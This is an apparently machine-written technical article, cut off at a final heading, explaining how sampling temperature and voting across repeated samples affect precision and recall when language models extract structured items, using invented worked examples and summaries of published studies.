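# Sampling temperature, precision and recall in language-model extraction, and what agreement between samples restores

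## Temperature, precision and recall in extraction

Structured extraction means turning free text into items of a fixed form, such as the names and dates in a medical note or the rows of a database. A large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, can do this from a plain instruction, but it may leave out items that the text contains or add items that the text doesn't support. The sampling temperature, a setting that governs how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one, can shift the balance between these two errors. A common response is to run the same request several times and keep whatever the answers agree on.

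### Marking an extraction

Take an invented sentence: "Maria Lind left Norsk Paper in May to join Halden Steel, which had just bought Orvik, a shipping firm in Bergen." Suppose the task asks for job moves, company purchases and company locations, each as a subject, a relation and an object. A careful human reader would write down four:

- (Lind, left, Norsk Paper)
- (Lind, joined, Halden Steel)
- (Halden Steel, bought, Orvik)
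- (Orvik, operates from, Bergen)

These are the gold items, the reference list for marking. Suppose the model returns three items: Lind left Norsk Paper, Lind joined Halden Steel, and Lind joined Orvik. The first two are correct, so they are true positives. The third is a false positive because the sentence reports no such move. The purchase and the location are false negatives, gold items that the model missed.

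Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 2/3 or 0.67. Recall is the share of gold items that the model found, TP / (TP + FN), here 2/4 or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), here 0.57. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers than an ordinary average is, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

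F1 doesn't show whether the errors are mostly false items or missed ones. A second output with all four gold items and six false ones has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.40, and its F1 is also 0.57. Someone who plans to check every item by hand would much prefer the second list, while someone who feeds the items straight into a payments system would probably want the first.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, had models remove protected health information (PHI), meaning details that could identify a patient, from 100 notes of a children's cancer service. Missing a name breaches a patient's privacy, which is more serious than losing some clinical content to a needless deletion. They therefore reported F2 as well as F1. F2 is 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall more weight.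 It separates the two invented outputs, giving the short list 0.53 and the long one 0.77.

Precision and recall both depend on what counts as a match and on the reference list. Palacios and colleagues counted a date that the model had masked as a name as a hit, but a partly masked identifier as a miss. They also reviewed again the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, and added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. That change alone lowered recall under the plainest prompt from 0.972 to 0.847 on those notes. The drop overstates the problem for the whole set, because the ten notes were chosen for their disagreement.

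### What temperature does

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, written z. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model then draws one token at random according to them. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, give the standard form, in which the temperature T divides each score first:

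pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The gap between the scores after dividing by T is 1/T, so halving the temperature doubles it.

| Temperature | Likelier token | Less likely token | Chance that ten such choices all go to the likelier token |
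|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.9% |

The last column is there because an extraction runs to hundreds of tokens, and small differences at each step compound. But raising the temperature never changes the tokens' ranking by probability.

As T falls toward zero, the probability of the top token goes to 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The formula divides by T, so software treats T = 0 as a special case and decodes greedily. Greedy decoding may not produce the most likely complete answer. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. If the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, the greedy text has probability 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

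In extraction, some token choices decide whether an item appears at all. After three items, the model writes either a comma and a fourth item or a closing bracket. Suppose that at T = 1 the bracket has probability 0.73 and the comma 0.27, and that a comma always leads to the same fourth item. That item then appears in 27% of sampled answers, so its inclusion probability, q, is 0.27. At T = 0.5, q falls to 0.12, and at T = 2 it rises to 0.38. Greedy decoding never lists the item. A higher temperature therefore raises recall if the item is true and lowers precision if it is false.

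A higher temperature can also shorten the list. If the comma that continues the list has probability 0.73 at T = 1, raising T from 0.5 to 2 lowers the item's q from 0.88 to 0.62, because the list stops early more often. In a two-way choice like this one, a higher temperature pulls every inclusion probability toward one half, raising it for items the model tends to omit and lowering it for items it tends to include.

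### Repeating a request at temperature zero

Hosted models often give different text on repeated runs even with greedy decoding, which in theory is deterministic. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each on five hosted models, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst run. On college mathematics, with five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it didn't produce identical text in all ten runs for any question.

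Those tests date from February 2025 and used models that are now old, but the researchers' explanation has held up. Atil and colleagues suspected that the variation came from providers processing many users' requests together for speed, because a small Llama model on their own hardware, without such optimisations, gave identical output each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traced the mechanism. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change a sum slightly. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling at the time, which users can't control. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can reverse which one scores higher, and everything after that point may change.

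The laboratory asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of requests no longer affected it, all 1,000 texts matched. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the repaired version.

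*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic". The variation at temperature zero is much smaller than the variation added by raising the temperature. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts and found that, at temperature zero, about 24% of runs of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and about 9% of runs of a small Llama model produced a distinct text. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run did.

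For extraction, the effect on the overall score can be slight. Palacios and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times at temperature zero on their ten re-marked notes, and F1 stayed between 0.905 and 0.910. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked Sonnet's work, F1 ranged from 0.890 to 0.942, and nearly all of that variation came from changes in precision. Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting, so the researchers could not hold it at zero, and they think this explains part of the spread.

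Several recent models share that restriction. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature setting and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it but ignores it. A request sent directly to OpenAI with a temperature returns an error. A similar request through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned a normal answer. Researchers can therefore easily believe that an experiment ran at temperature zero when it didn't.

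### Combining several samples

If a single run is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to take several. The best-known method, self-consistency, was first used on questions with one short answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning, but replaced the single greedy run with 40 samples at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7. They then discarded the reasoning and returned the most frequent final answer. Their idea was that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems.

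That was a 2022 model with a lot of room to improve. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, tested voting on two sets of questions with two possible answers. Voting brought clear gains in some settings and almost none in others, depending on how strongly repeated answers tended to be right or wrong together. Liu warns that "consistency is not correctness", since samples may agree because the model reliably solves a question or because it reliably makes the same mistake.

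An answer can also win the vote without a majority. Suppose four of ten samples answer 18, which is correct, and the other six give six different numbers. Then 18 wins with 40% of the votes. If those six all answer 26, then 26 wins. Coverage counts a question as solved when at least one sample is right, so it counts this one as solved in both cases. But measuring coverage requires the answer key, and coverage doesn't show which of the ten samples is right.

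Self-consistency needs answers that can match exactly, as Wang and colleagues noted, and lists seldom do. If a text has 20 true items and each has an independent 0.9 chance of appearing in a sample, only about 12% of samples will contain the complete list, and the rest will be spread across many different partial lists. Yet each item will appear in about 90% of samples. Because each item can be right, wrong or missing separately, it makes sense to count the votes item by item.

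An item's vote share is the fraction of sampled answers that contain it, and a vote threshold is the share it needs to stay in the final list. A threshold of one half gives a majority vote on items. A union keeps every item that appears at least once, and unanimity keeps only those that appear every time. Palacios and colleagues tried keeping a redaction when at least two of three runs had made it. The University of Maryland course page *Correct and consistent extraction* advises students to use an extracted answer only if a high percentage of attempts agree on it. The page also notes that two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. "Maria Lind" and "Lind" have to count as one person before votes are added up.

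Suppose we take three samples for the sentence about Lind. The first is the imperfect output from before, with both of her moves and the false job at Orvik. The second includes her departure from Norsk Paper and the purchase of Orvik. The third includes her move to Halden Steel and the purchase of Orvik.

| Rule | What it keeps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Three true items and the false one | 0.75 | 0.75 |
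| Vote threshold of one half | Three true items | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Unanimity | Nothing | undefined | 0 |
| Most frequent whole answer | One of three tied lists | 0.67 or 1.00 | 0.50 |

The majority vote produces a better list than any of the three samples, and no single sample contains all of its items. No rule recovers the location in Bergen, because no sample mentions it. Methods that combine samples can drop false items or collect scattered true ones, but they can't add an item the model never wrote. The choice of rule also determines how a change of temperature affects the final list, since a union includes an extra item that appears in one sample out of ten, while a majority vote excludes it.

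## A worked example: eight candidate items and eleven samples

A toy model with invented numbers is enough to calculate exactly what temperature does to one answer, to a union and to a vote. Suppose a text offers eight candidate items, four true and four false, and the language model settles each one with a single yes-or-no choice that doesn't affect the others. Call z the score for including the item minus the score for leaving it out. With only two options, the softmax reduces to

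q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

where q is the item's inclusion probability. Greedy decoding lists every item with a positive z and no others.

| Item | Status | Score gap z | q at T = 0.1 | q at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 3 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| B | true | 2 | 1.000 | 0.881 |
| C | true | 1 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| D | true | −0.5 | 0.007 | 0.378 |
| E | false | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.622 |
| F | false | −1 | 0.000 | 0.269 |
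| G | false | −2 | 0.000 | 0.119 |
| H | false | −3 | 0.000 | 0.047 |

The greedy answer is A, B, C and E. It misses D and wrongly includes E, so its precision and recall are both 0.75. D and E are the two most borderline items.

For sampled answers, precision here means the expected number of true items in the output divided by the expected number of all items. This is equivalent to pooling the counts from a very large number of such texts, which researchers call micro-averaging. Khalighinejad, Circi and colleagues (2024) score extracted lists this way in *Extracting Polymer Nanocomposite Samples from Full-Length Documents*. Averaging the precision of each answer would give a slightly different figure, and precision is undefined for an empty answer.

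At T = 1, one sample contains on average 0.953 + 0.881 + 0.731 + 0.378 = 2.94 true items and 1.06 false ones. Precision is 2.94/4.00 and recall is 2.94/4, so both are 0.74.

### From one sample to eleven

An item is absent from a union only if every sample leaves it out. With k independent samples, that happens with probability (1 − q)^k, so the item's chance of being in the union is

1 − (1 − q)^k

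A vote that requires at least m of the k samples adds up the chances of m appearances, m + 1 appearances and so on up to k. This sum is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

Σ (from j = m to k) C(k, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(k − j)

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of k. Setting m = 1 gives the union formula, and m = k gives q^k, the chance of a unanimous vote. Liu uses the same sum to calculate the chance that a majority of an odd number of calls answer a yes-or-no question correctly. Liu also proves that an even number of votes, with ties broken at random, does exactly as well as one fewer vote. Ten votes are therefore no better than nine, and eleven is a sensible number.

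Applying the formulas to all eight items gives these results:

| Rule | Precision, T = 0.1 | Recall, T = 0.1 | Precision, T = 1 | Recall, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Union of eleven | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| At least six of eleven | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Raising the temperature sharply increases the union's recall but lowers its precision. At T = 0.1 the eleven samples are nearly identical, so pooling them adds little except a 7% chance of catching D. At T = 1 the union catches D 99% of the time, which takes recall to just under 1.00, but it also includes F 97% of the time, G 75% and H 41%. The pooled list has about seven items, of which four are true. F1 barely reflects this change, falling only from 0.76 to 0.72, because the 0.23 rise in recall offsets most of the effect of the 0.19 drop in precision.

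A union is still a good choice when missed items are the main worry. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) describes a test that drew five extraction samples per passage from DeepSeek-V3.2. The same model then merged the five into one list meant to be better, but that list's recall was 0.073 lower than the union's. No rule that only picks items from the samples can have higher recall than their union, so a comparison on recall alone was likely to favour the union.

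The single sample's scores barely change, partly because of the numbers chosen here. The false items' gaps are the true items' gaps with the signs reversed, so the expected length of a single answer is four items at any temperature, and precision always equals recall. Real texts allow far more wrong items than right ones. If we add ten more false candidates with a gap of −3 each, nothing changes at T = 0.1. At T = 1, the precision of a single sample falls to 0.66 while its recall stays at 0.74, and the precision of the union falls to 0.35. The majority vote's precision stays at 0.79, because an item with a 4.7% chance of appearing in each sample almost never gets six votes out of eleven.

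### Why the majority beat the greedy answer

The majority vote scored 0.79 at T = 1, and the greedy answer scored 0.75. The gain comes from having so few samples. With eleven votes, D, a correct item the model tends to omit, still gets in 20% of the time by luck, and E, an incorrect item it tends to include, drops out 20% of the time. C, which is correct, is lost only 5% of the time. Voting helps here because the model's two mistakes happen to be close calls, which chance reverses more often than clear ones.

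Suppose instead that the mistakes have the largest gaps in absolute value: the true items have gaps of 2, 1, 0.5 and −3, and the false ones 3, −0.5, −1 and −2. The greedy answer again has precision and recall of 0.75, but the eleven-sample majority at T = 1 now scores 0.69 on both. A majority vote over a few samples can therefore score higher or lower than the greedy answer. With 101 samples, the majority in the original example returns to 0.75.

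### Where a vote threshold cuts

The return to 0.75 holds generally. As the number of samples grows, an item's vote share settles at its inclusion probability, by the law of large numbers. A threshold t then keeps the item if q is greater than t, and the formula for q turns this into a condition on the score gap:

1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)) > t
exp(−z / T) < (1 − t) / t
z > T · log(t / (1 − t))

The logarithm is natural. When t is one half, t / (1 − t) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the condition becomes z > 0, which does not depend on T. Greedy decoding follows the same rule. With enough samples, a majority vote on single yes-or-no decisions therefore returns the greedy answer at every temperature above zero, including its mistakes.

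*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) applies the same law-of-large-numbers argument to votes on complete answers. If a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote picks the right one approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

The number of samples needed depends on the temperature. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that uses the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up. For a choice between two answers, K votes return the more frequent one with probability at least 1 − exp(−Kγ² / 2). Item E has a margin of 0.245 at T = 1, so 100 votes guarantee a 95% chance of matching the greedy decision. A slightly different bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives 99. Both bounds overestimate the votes needed, since the binomial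 formula gives 95% at about 45. By the same formula, 11 votes are enough at T = 0.5, and about 170 are needed at T = 2. For a close call, the margin is roughly z / 2T and the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so doubling the temperature roughly quadruples the number of votes.

At every other threshold, the condition still depends on temperature. The next table gives the results for an unlimited number of samples. Each cell lists the cut-off in z, followed by precision and recall.

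| Temperature | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.14: 0.75, 0.75 | 0: 0.75, 0.75 | 0.14: 0.75, 0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.69: 0.80, 1.00 | 0: 0.75, 0.75 | 0.69: 1.00, 0.75 |
| 1 | −1.39: 0.67, 1.00 | 0: 0.75, 0.75 | 1.39: 1.00, 0.50 |
| 2 | −2.77: 0.57, 1.00 | 0: 0.75, 0.75 | 2.77: 1.00, 0.25 |

Raising the temperature raises the cut-off for a high threshold, which lowers recall, and lowers the cut-off for a low threshold, which usually lowers precision. A stricter threshold never raises recall and doesn't always raise precision. At T = 0.5, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers precision from 0.80 to 0.75, because it removes only D, a true item.

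Keeping the same cut-off, z*, when the temperature changes means resetting the threshold to 1 / (1 + exp(−z* / T)). If false items are the bigger worry, the best cut-off in this example is 0.7, which keeps A, B and C and drops E. It corresponds to a threshold of 0.59 at T = 2, 0.67 at T = 1, 0.80 at T = 0.5 and 0.999 at T = 0.1. At T = 0.1, E appears in 99.3% of samples and C in 99.995%, so telling them apart takes hundreds of samples. Eleven samples would all include E 93% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes samples agree more, which removes most of the information that a vote share could give about the size of the gap.

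Medical records offer a practical case for a high threshold. In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked many copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three heart measurements in each of 500 surgical reports, and accepted an answer only if enough copies gave it. For the severity of mitral regurgitation, a leaking heart valve, the accepted answers were right 70% of the time at the loosest threshold and 93% at the strictest, but more reports got no answer. They used a temperature of 1 instead of the default 0.6. If each measurement were a single yes-or-no decision, a threshold of 0.8 would correspond to a logit gap of 1.39 at temperature 1 and 0.83 at 0.6, so a threshold chosen at one temperature would be wrong for the other.

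Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues also found that temperature rarely changed the vote's final answer. They suggest that temperature affects how often the model gives scattered wrong answers but not the balance between the right answer and its main rival. This is nearly true for a choice made in one token. If the two answers' scores differ by z, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(z / T), which changes with temperature but never crosses 1, so the same answer remains more probable.

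The best threshold must be found by experiment, and it may be close to one half. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026) reports a test of three prompts with 60 samples each, 180 in all. The overall score rose with the threshold, peaked at 0.529 when an item needed 100 votes, and then fell. Requiring a strict majority of 91 votes gave a score of 0.521. The score also stopped improving after about 15 samples per prompt, where it was 0.520, and stayed between 0.519 and 0.523 from there to 60.

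### Items of many tokens

The proof depends on each item being a single decision. When an item takes several tokens, as a company's name does, temperature can change which item wins the vote, even with unlimited samples.

This example again uses the invented sentence about Maria Lind, and the model has to name the company that bought Orvik. At T = 1, it starts with "Halden" with probability 0.40 and always completes the name correctly as "Halden Steel". It starts with "Norsk" with probability 0.60, and then writes either "Norsk Paper" or a garbled "Norsk Steel" with almost equal probability.

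| Answer | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Halden Steel | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Norsk Paper | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Norsk Steel | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Greedy decoding takes "Norsk" and then "Paper", so it gets the question wrong. A large vote returns Halden Steel at T = 1 but Norsk Paper at T = 0.5. The lower temperature strengthens "Norsk", the likelier first token, even though its probability is then split between two continuations.

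These numbers adapt an example that Karan and Du (2025) use in *Reasoning with Sampling* to show that low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token choice separately. It is often mistaken for sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) points out that low-temperature sampling cannot account for how a choice affects later tokens. A 2026 follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper spreads the probability of the likelier first token over a very large number of endings, so that low-temperature sampling and sharpening of whole texts have almost no outputs in common.

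In the general case, Dufour and colleagues write the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that ends in that answer. Each sequence's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities at temperature T. Changing T can change how answers rank under this formula, but not under the two-way formula for q. The sum is also why voting can improve on greedy decoding, since the many sequences that end in a right answer can together be more probable than the single greedy sequence.

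The effect is large on some tasks and almost absent on others. With 50 samples at T = 0.7, Dufour and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 63.3% to 77.7% on a set of mathematics problems, but only from 65.2% to 65.3% on a story task with answers of at most 64 tokens. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took enough samples on mathematics problems for the accuracy of the vote to settle. As they raised the temperature, single answers became less accurate and the settled vote became more accurate, often until about T = 1. The vote also needed more samples to settle at higher temperatures, as expected from the margins above.

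Halden Steel is the most frequent answer at T = 1, but only 40% of samples contain it, so a vote threshold of one half would reject all three names and leave the field empty.

### Items that depend on earlier ones

An item can appear only if the list hasn't already ended. Suppose a text has ten true items, the model always lists them in the same order, and before each one it continues the list with probability 0.9 at T = 1. The greedy answer has all ten. But in samples, each item appears less often than the one before it. The first appears in 90% of samples, the sixth in 53% and the seventh in 48%. A majority vote with unlimited samples therefore keeps only the first six items, and recall falls from 1.00 to 0.60.

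At T = 0.5 the chance of continuing rises to 0.988, the tenth item appears in 88% of samples, and the same vote keeps the full list. In this example a majority vote can do worse than greedy decoding, and its result depends heavily on the temperature, even though every item is true and each separate decision favours including it. Real models vary the order of their lists, which would reduce the effect for later items, but I expect majority voting to lose the most on long lists.

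### Several wordings of one item

An item can also fail a majority vote because samples word it differently. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" can mean the same thing, and since probabilities add up to 1, any probability given to one wording is unavailable to the other. In extraction, suppose 40% of samples give the buyer as "Halden Steel", 30% give "Halden Steel AS", and 30% leave the purchase out. The fact appears in 70% of samples, but a majority vote on exact strings drops it because neither wording reaches half.

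Lowering the temperature to 0.25 would raise the first wording's share of samples to 61%, which is above one half. The result of a vote on exact strings therefore depends on temperature even at a threshold of one half. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which wording can't matter in a multiple-choice question: the total probability of all strings outside the listed options must be smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the Halden example, the stray wording has probability 0.30 and the gap between the first wording and omission is 0.10, so the condition fails.

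Khalighinejad and colleagues converted chemical names to a standard form before scoring, because "silica" and "silicon dioxide" are the same material. Standardizing wordings before the vote restores the missing fact about Halden Steel, with 70% of the votes. The vote still depends on temperature, because the merged item's probability is again a sum over several routes. If omission has probability 0.40 and the two wordings 0.30 each, the merged item has a vote share of 0.60 at T = 1, 0.53 at T = 0.5 and 0.39 at T = 0.25. A majority vote keeps it at the first two temperatures and drops it at the third.

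## Temperature with a single answer: clinical abstracts, meeting transcripts and recent models

In the calculated example, a single answer had precision and recall of about 0.75 at both T = 0.1 and T = 1. That similarity depended on invented score gaps. Tests on real models give conflicting results about how much temperature matters when only one answer is drawn, partly because some tests use very few items.

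### One number from each clinical abstract

Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024) tested the widest range of temperatures in *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini at nine temperatures from 0 to 2. Both models are now old, so their scores are out of date, but the way they failed is still instructive.

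One task was to extract the number of people randomized from each of 996 abstracts of randomized trials in seven leading journals. Two physicians had independently recorded the correct numbers, checking the full paper where the abstract was unclear. The other task was to decide, for each of 900 abstracts, whether the paper reported a randomized trial and whether it was about cancer.

Temperature hardly affected the labels. For the trial label, GPT-4o's precision stayed between 0.915 and 0.923 and its recall was 1.000 at every temperature. GPT-4o mini also had a recall of 1.000 throughout, with precision between 0.842 and 0.854. For the cancer label, GPT-4o's recall ranged from 0.967 to 0.988, a difference of about five papers out of roughly 240.

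The mistakes were as stable as the correct answers. At T = 0, GPT-4o found all 421 trials but also mislabelled 39 other papers as trials, and at T = 1 it mislabelled 36. Few of these decisions can have been close. If the scores for yes and no differ by 10, the likelier answer still has a probability of 0.999 at T = 1.5 and 0.993 at T = 2, whether it is right or wrong.

### Garbled answers and hidden misses

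High temperatures did damage the format of the answers. The prompt asked for a single integer, and Windisch and colleagues counted an answer as usable only if software could convert it to one. Up to T = 1.5, about 99% of answers from both models were usable. At T = 2, only 89.2% of GPT-4o's answers and 90.2% of GPT-4o mini's were usable. Many of the unusable answers were nonsense, though some began with a plausible answer. One started with "849" and continued with fragments of several languages.

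The accuracy scores don't show this damage because they cover only usable answers. The next table gives GPT-4o's results, with a number counted as correct if it was within 1% of the physicians' figure. The last column is the product of the two before it, which gives the share of all 996 abstracts with a correct number.

| Temperature | Usable answers | Correct, among usable answers | Correct, among all abstracts |
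|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| 1.5 | 98.7% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 1.75 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 95.3% | 85.0% |

Each abstract has one number to find, so the third column works as precision and the fourth as recall. Between T = 0 and T = 2, precision rises by about one point and recall falls by about eight. GPT-4o got about 78 fewer abstracts right at T = 2 than at T = 0, even though T = 2 has the highest precision.

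The perfect recall on the trial label has the same flaw. At T = 2, GPT-4o gave usable labels for 840 of the 900 abstracts. The published accuracy and precision imply that it correctly labelled between 390 and 395 of the 421 trials, so its recall over the whole set was about 0.93.

Leaving out failed answers can also raise the score on the rest. Windisch and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to produce garbled output when an abstract doesn't state the number outright and the model has to work it out. If so, leaving out garbled answers removes more of the hard cases. GPT-4o's improvement at T = 2 fits this explanation, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy on usable answers was 92.7% at T = 0 and 92.9% at T = 2, so any effect was small.

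Average error is also a poor guide here because one very wrong answer can raise it sharply. GPT-4o's mean percentage error rose from 1.7% at T = 1.25 to 3.8% at T = 1.5, while the share of answers within 10% of the truth fell only from 96.6% to 96.2%. A single number about twenty times too large would be enough to cause that rise.

The format holds up until about T = 1.5 and then fails quickly. The softmax can produce this pattern when there are very many wrong tokens, because each one stays extremely unlikely while their combined probability grows very fast with temperature. For example, if the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and the right one scores 29 points above every other, the chance of drawing a wrong token is 0.08% at T = 1.5, 1.3% at T = 1.75 and 9% at T = 2. After one stray token, the model has to continue from text that makes no sense, and the rest of the answer tends to be nonsense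 too.

Windisch and colleagues conclude that temperatures up to 1.5 perform comparably for this kind of work, but they capped answers at 10 tokens. A pair of labels takes roughly six tokens, and GPT-4o mini got the format wrong for 0.4% of abstracts at T = 1.5. If a 200-token list of extracted items failed at the same rate per token, about one list in eight would contain a format error at T = 1.5, about half at T = 1.75 and more than nine in ten at T = 2. This is a rough extrapolation, but temperatures that are safe for a single integer need not be safe for a page of records.

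Software could recover some garbled answers by reading only the number at the start. It could also enforce the format during generation by blocking any token that would break it, as OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature does. Windisch and colleagues left open whether that would help, noting that it might turn garbled answers into well-formed wrong ones. Recall, measured over all abstracts, would rise only if some of the forced answers were right, while precision would probably fall. The wrong answers would also be harder to spot than garbled ones.

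### Sixteen requirements in twelve conversations

Temperature can have more effect when the length of the list is unknown, because the model also decides how many items to include. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, tested a system called LENS on transcripts of twelve interviews at the cybersecurity company eSentire. In each interview, staff described their work for about an hour. LENS, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, listed their explicit requests for new software. One researcher wrote the reference list, and experts at the company checked it.

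The researchers ran the system at four temperatures. Precision was 50% at T = 0, 64% at T = 0.35, 73% at T = 0.7 and 41% at T = 1. Recall was 94% at T = 0 and T = 1, and 100% at the two temperatures in between. They conclude that both very low and very high temperatures can harm extraction, and they used T = 0.7 for the rest of their study.

These percentages come from very small counts. At T = 0.7 the system listed 22 requirements with 73% precision and perfect recall, so 16 were correct and the reference list held 16. The counts for the other rows can be calculated from that reference total.

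| Temperature | Requirements listed | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.35 | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 1 | 37 | 15 | 22 |

The second row doesn't quite fit, because 16 out of 26 is 62%. A list of 25 would give the published 64%.

Recall differs by only one requirement, which Claude found at the middle temperatures and missed at the lowest and highest. With one total for each temperature and no mention of repeated runs, this difference is not evidence that temperature affects recall. Claude could easily miss one more or one fewer item on a second run of the same request.

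The false items offer somewhat better evidence. If false items occurred independently and at the same rate in every run, a split as uneven as 6 and 22 would occur in about 0.4% of pairs of runs, and one as uneven as 6 and 15 in about 8%. So T = 1 probably did produce more false items than T = 0.7, but the advantage of 0.7 over 0 could well be chance. Both percentages are too low, because the researchers picked the best of four settings after seeing the scores, and because false items probably come in groups, since one misreading of the task can produce several.

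The calculated model gives another reason to doubt the peak at 0.7. In that model, every item in the greedy answer is more likely than not to appear at any temperature. If the 15 false items at T = 0 were separate decisions, more than seven of them should remain on average at T = 0.7, and new false items should appear as well. The system listed only six false items at that temperature. Either luck played a part, or the items depended on one another, for instance because the model ended some lists earlier.

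Many of the false items also seem to have come from how the model read the task, which temperature doesn't directly change. In about two-thirds of them, someone described manual work without asking to automate it, a case the prompt ruled out. The rest were remarks about tools that already existed. The reported shares of 66%, 17% and 17% match four, one and one of the six false items at T = 0.7. Ten runs at each temperature would have shown how much the counts vary between runs. The test gives no good reason to choose 0.7 over 0 for another set of transcripts.

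### An older model that did best at zero

The usual advice for extraction has been to set the temperature to zero. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, using Codex, an OpenAI model built for writing code. Their few-shot prompts gave the model some labelled examples before the text to be processed. The three tasks were to find named entities of 66 types, relations of 41 types and events of 33 types.

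| Task | F1 at T = 0 | F1 at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 48.5 | 40.9 |
| Relations | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Events | 42.9 | 35.6 |

A single answer lost between 7 and 14 points at the higher temperature. The drops are large and the scores are averages over five different sets of labelled examples, so this evidence is more reliable than the LENS figures. Ma and colleagues also tried self-consistency at T = 0.7, which raised the scores to 52.1, 53.4 and 45.6. Voting therefore recovered nearly all of the loss from sampling, and on two of the tasks it beat the single greedy answer. Combining five answers at T = 0 scored higher on all three tasks, at 53.5, 58.6 and 46.3. They used a single answer at T = 0 for their main experiments.

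They published only F1 for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the higher temperature added false items or missed true ones. Elsewhere in the same work, they found that the models had a strong tendency to label things that should have been left unlabeled.

GPT-4o showed no comparable loss at T = 0.75 a year later. Its tasks were much easier, requiring one number or two labels rather than a choice among dozens of types. Codex's scores near 50 also suggest that it often gave several answers similar probabilities, which makes sampling more likely to change the answer. The two results are compatible if temperature matters mainly where the model is uncertain, but no experiment here varied task difficulty and model separately.

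### The same questions at zero and one

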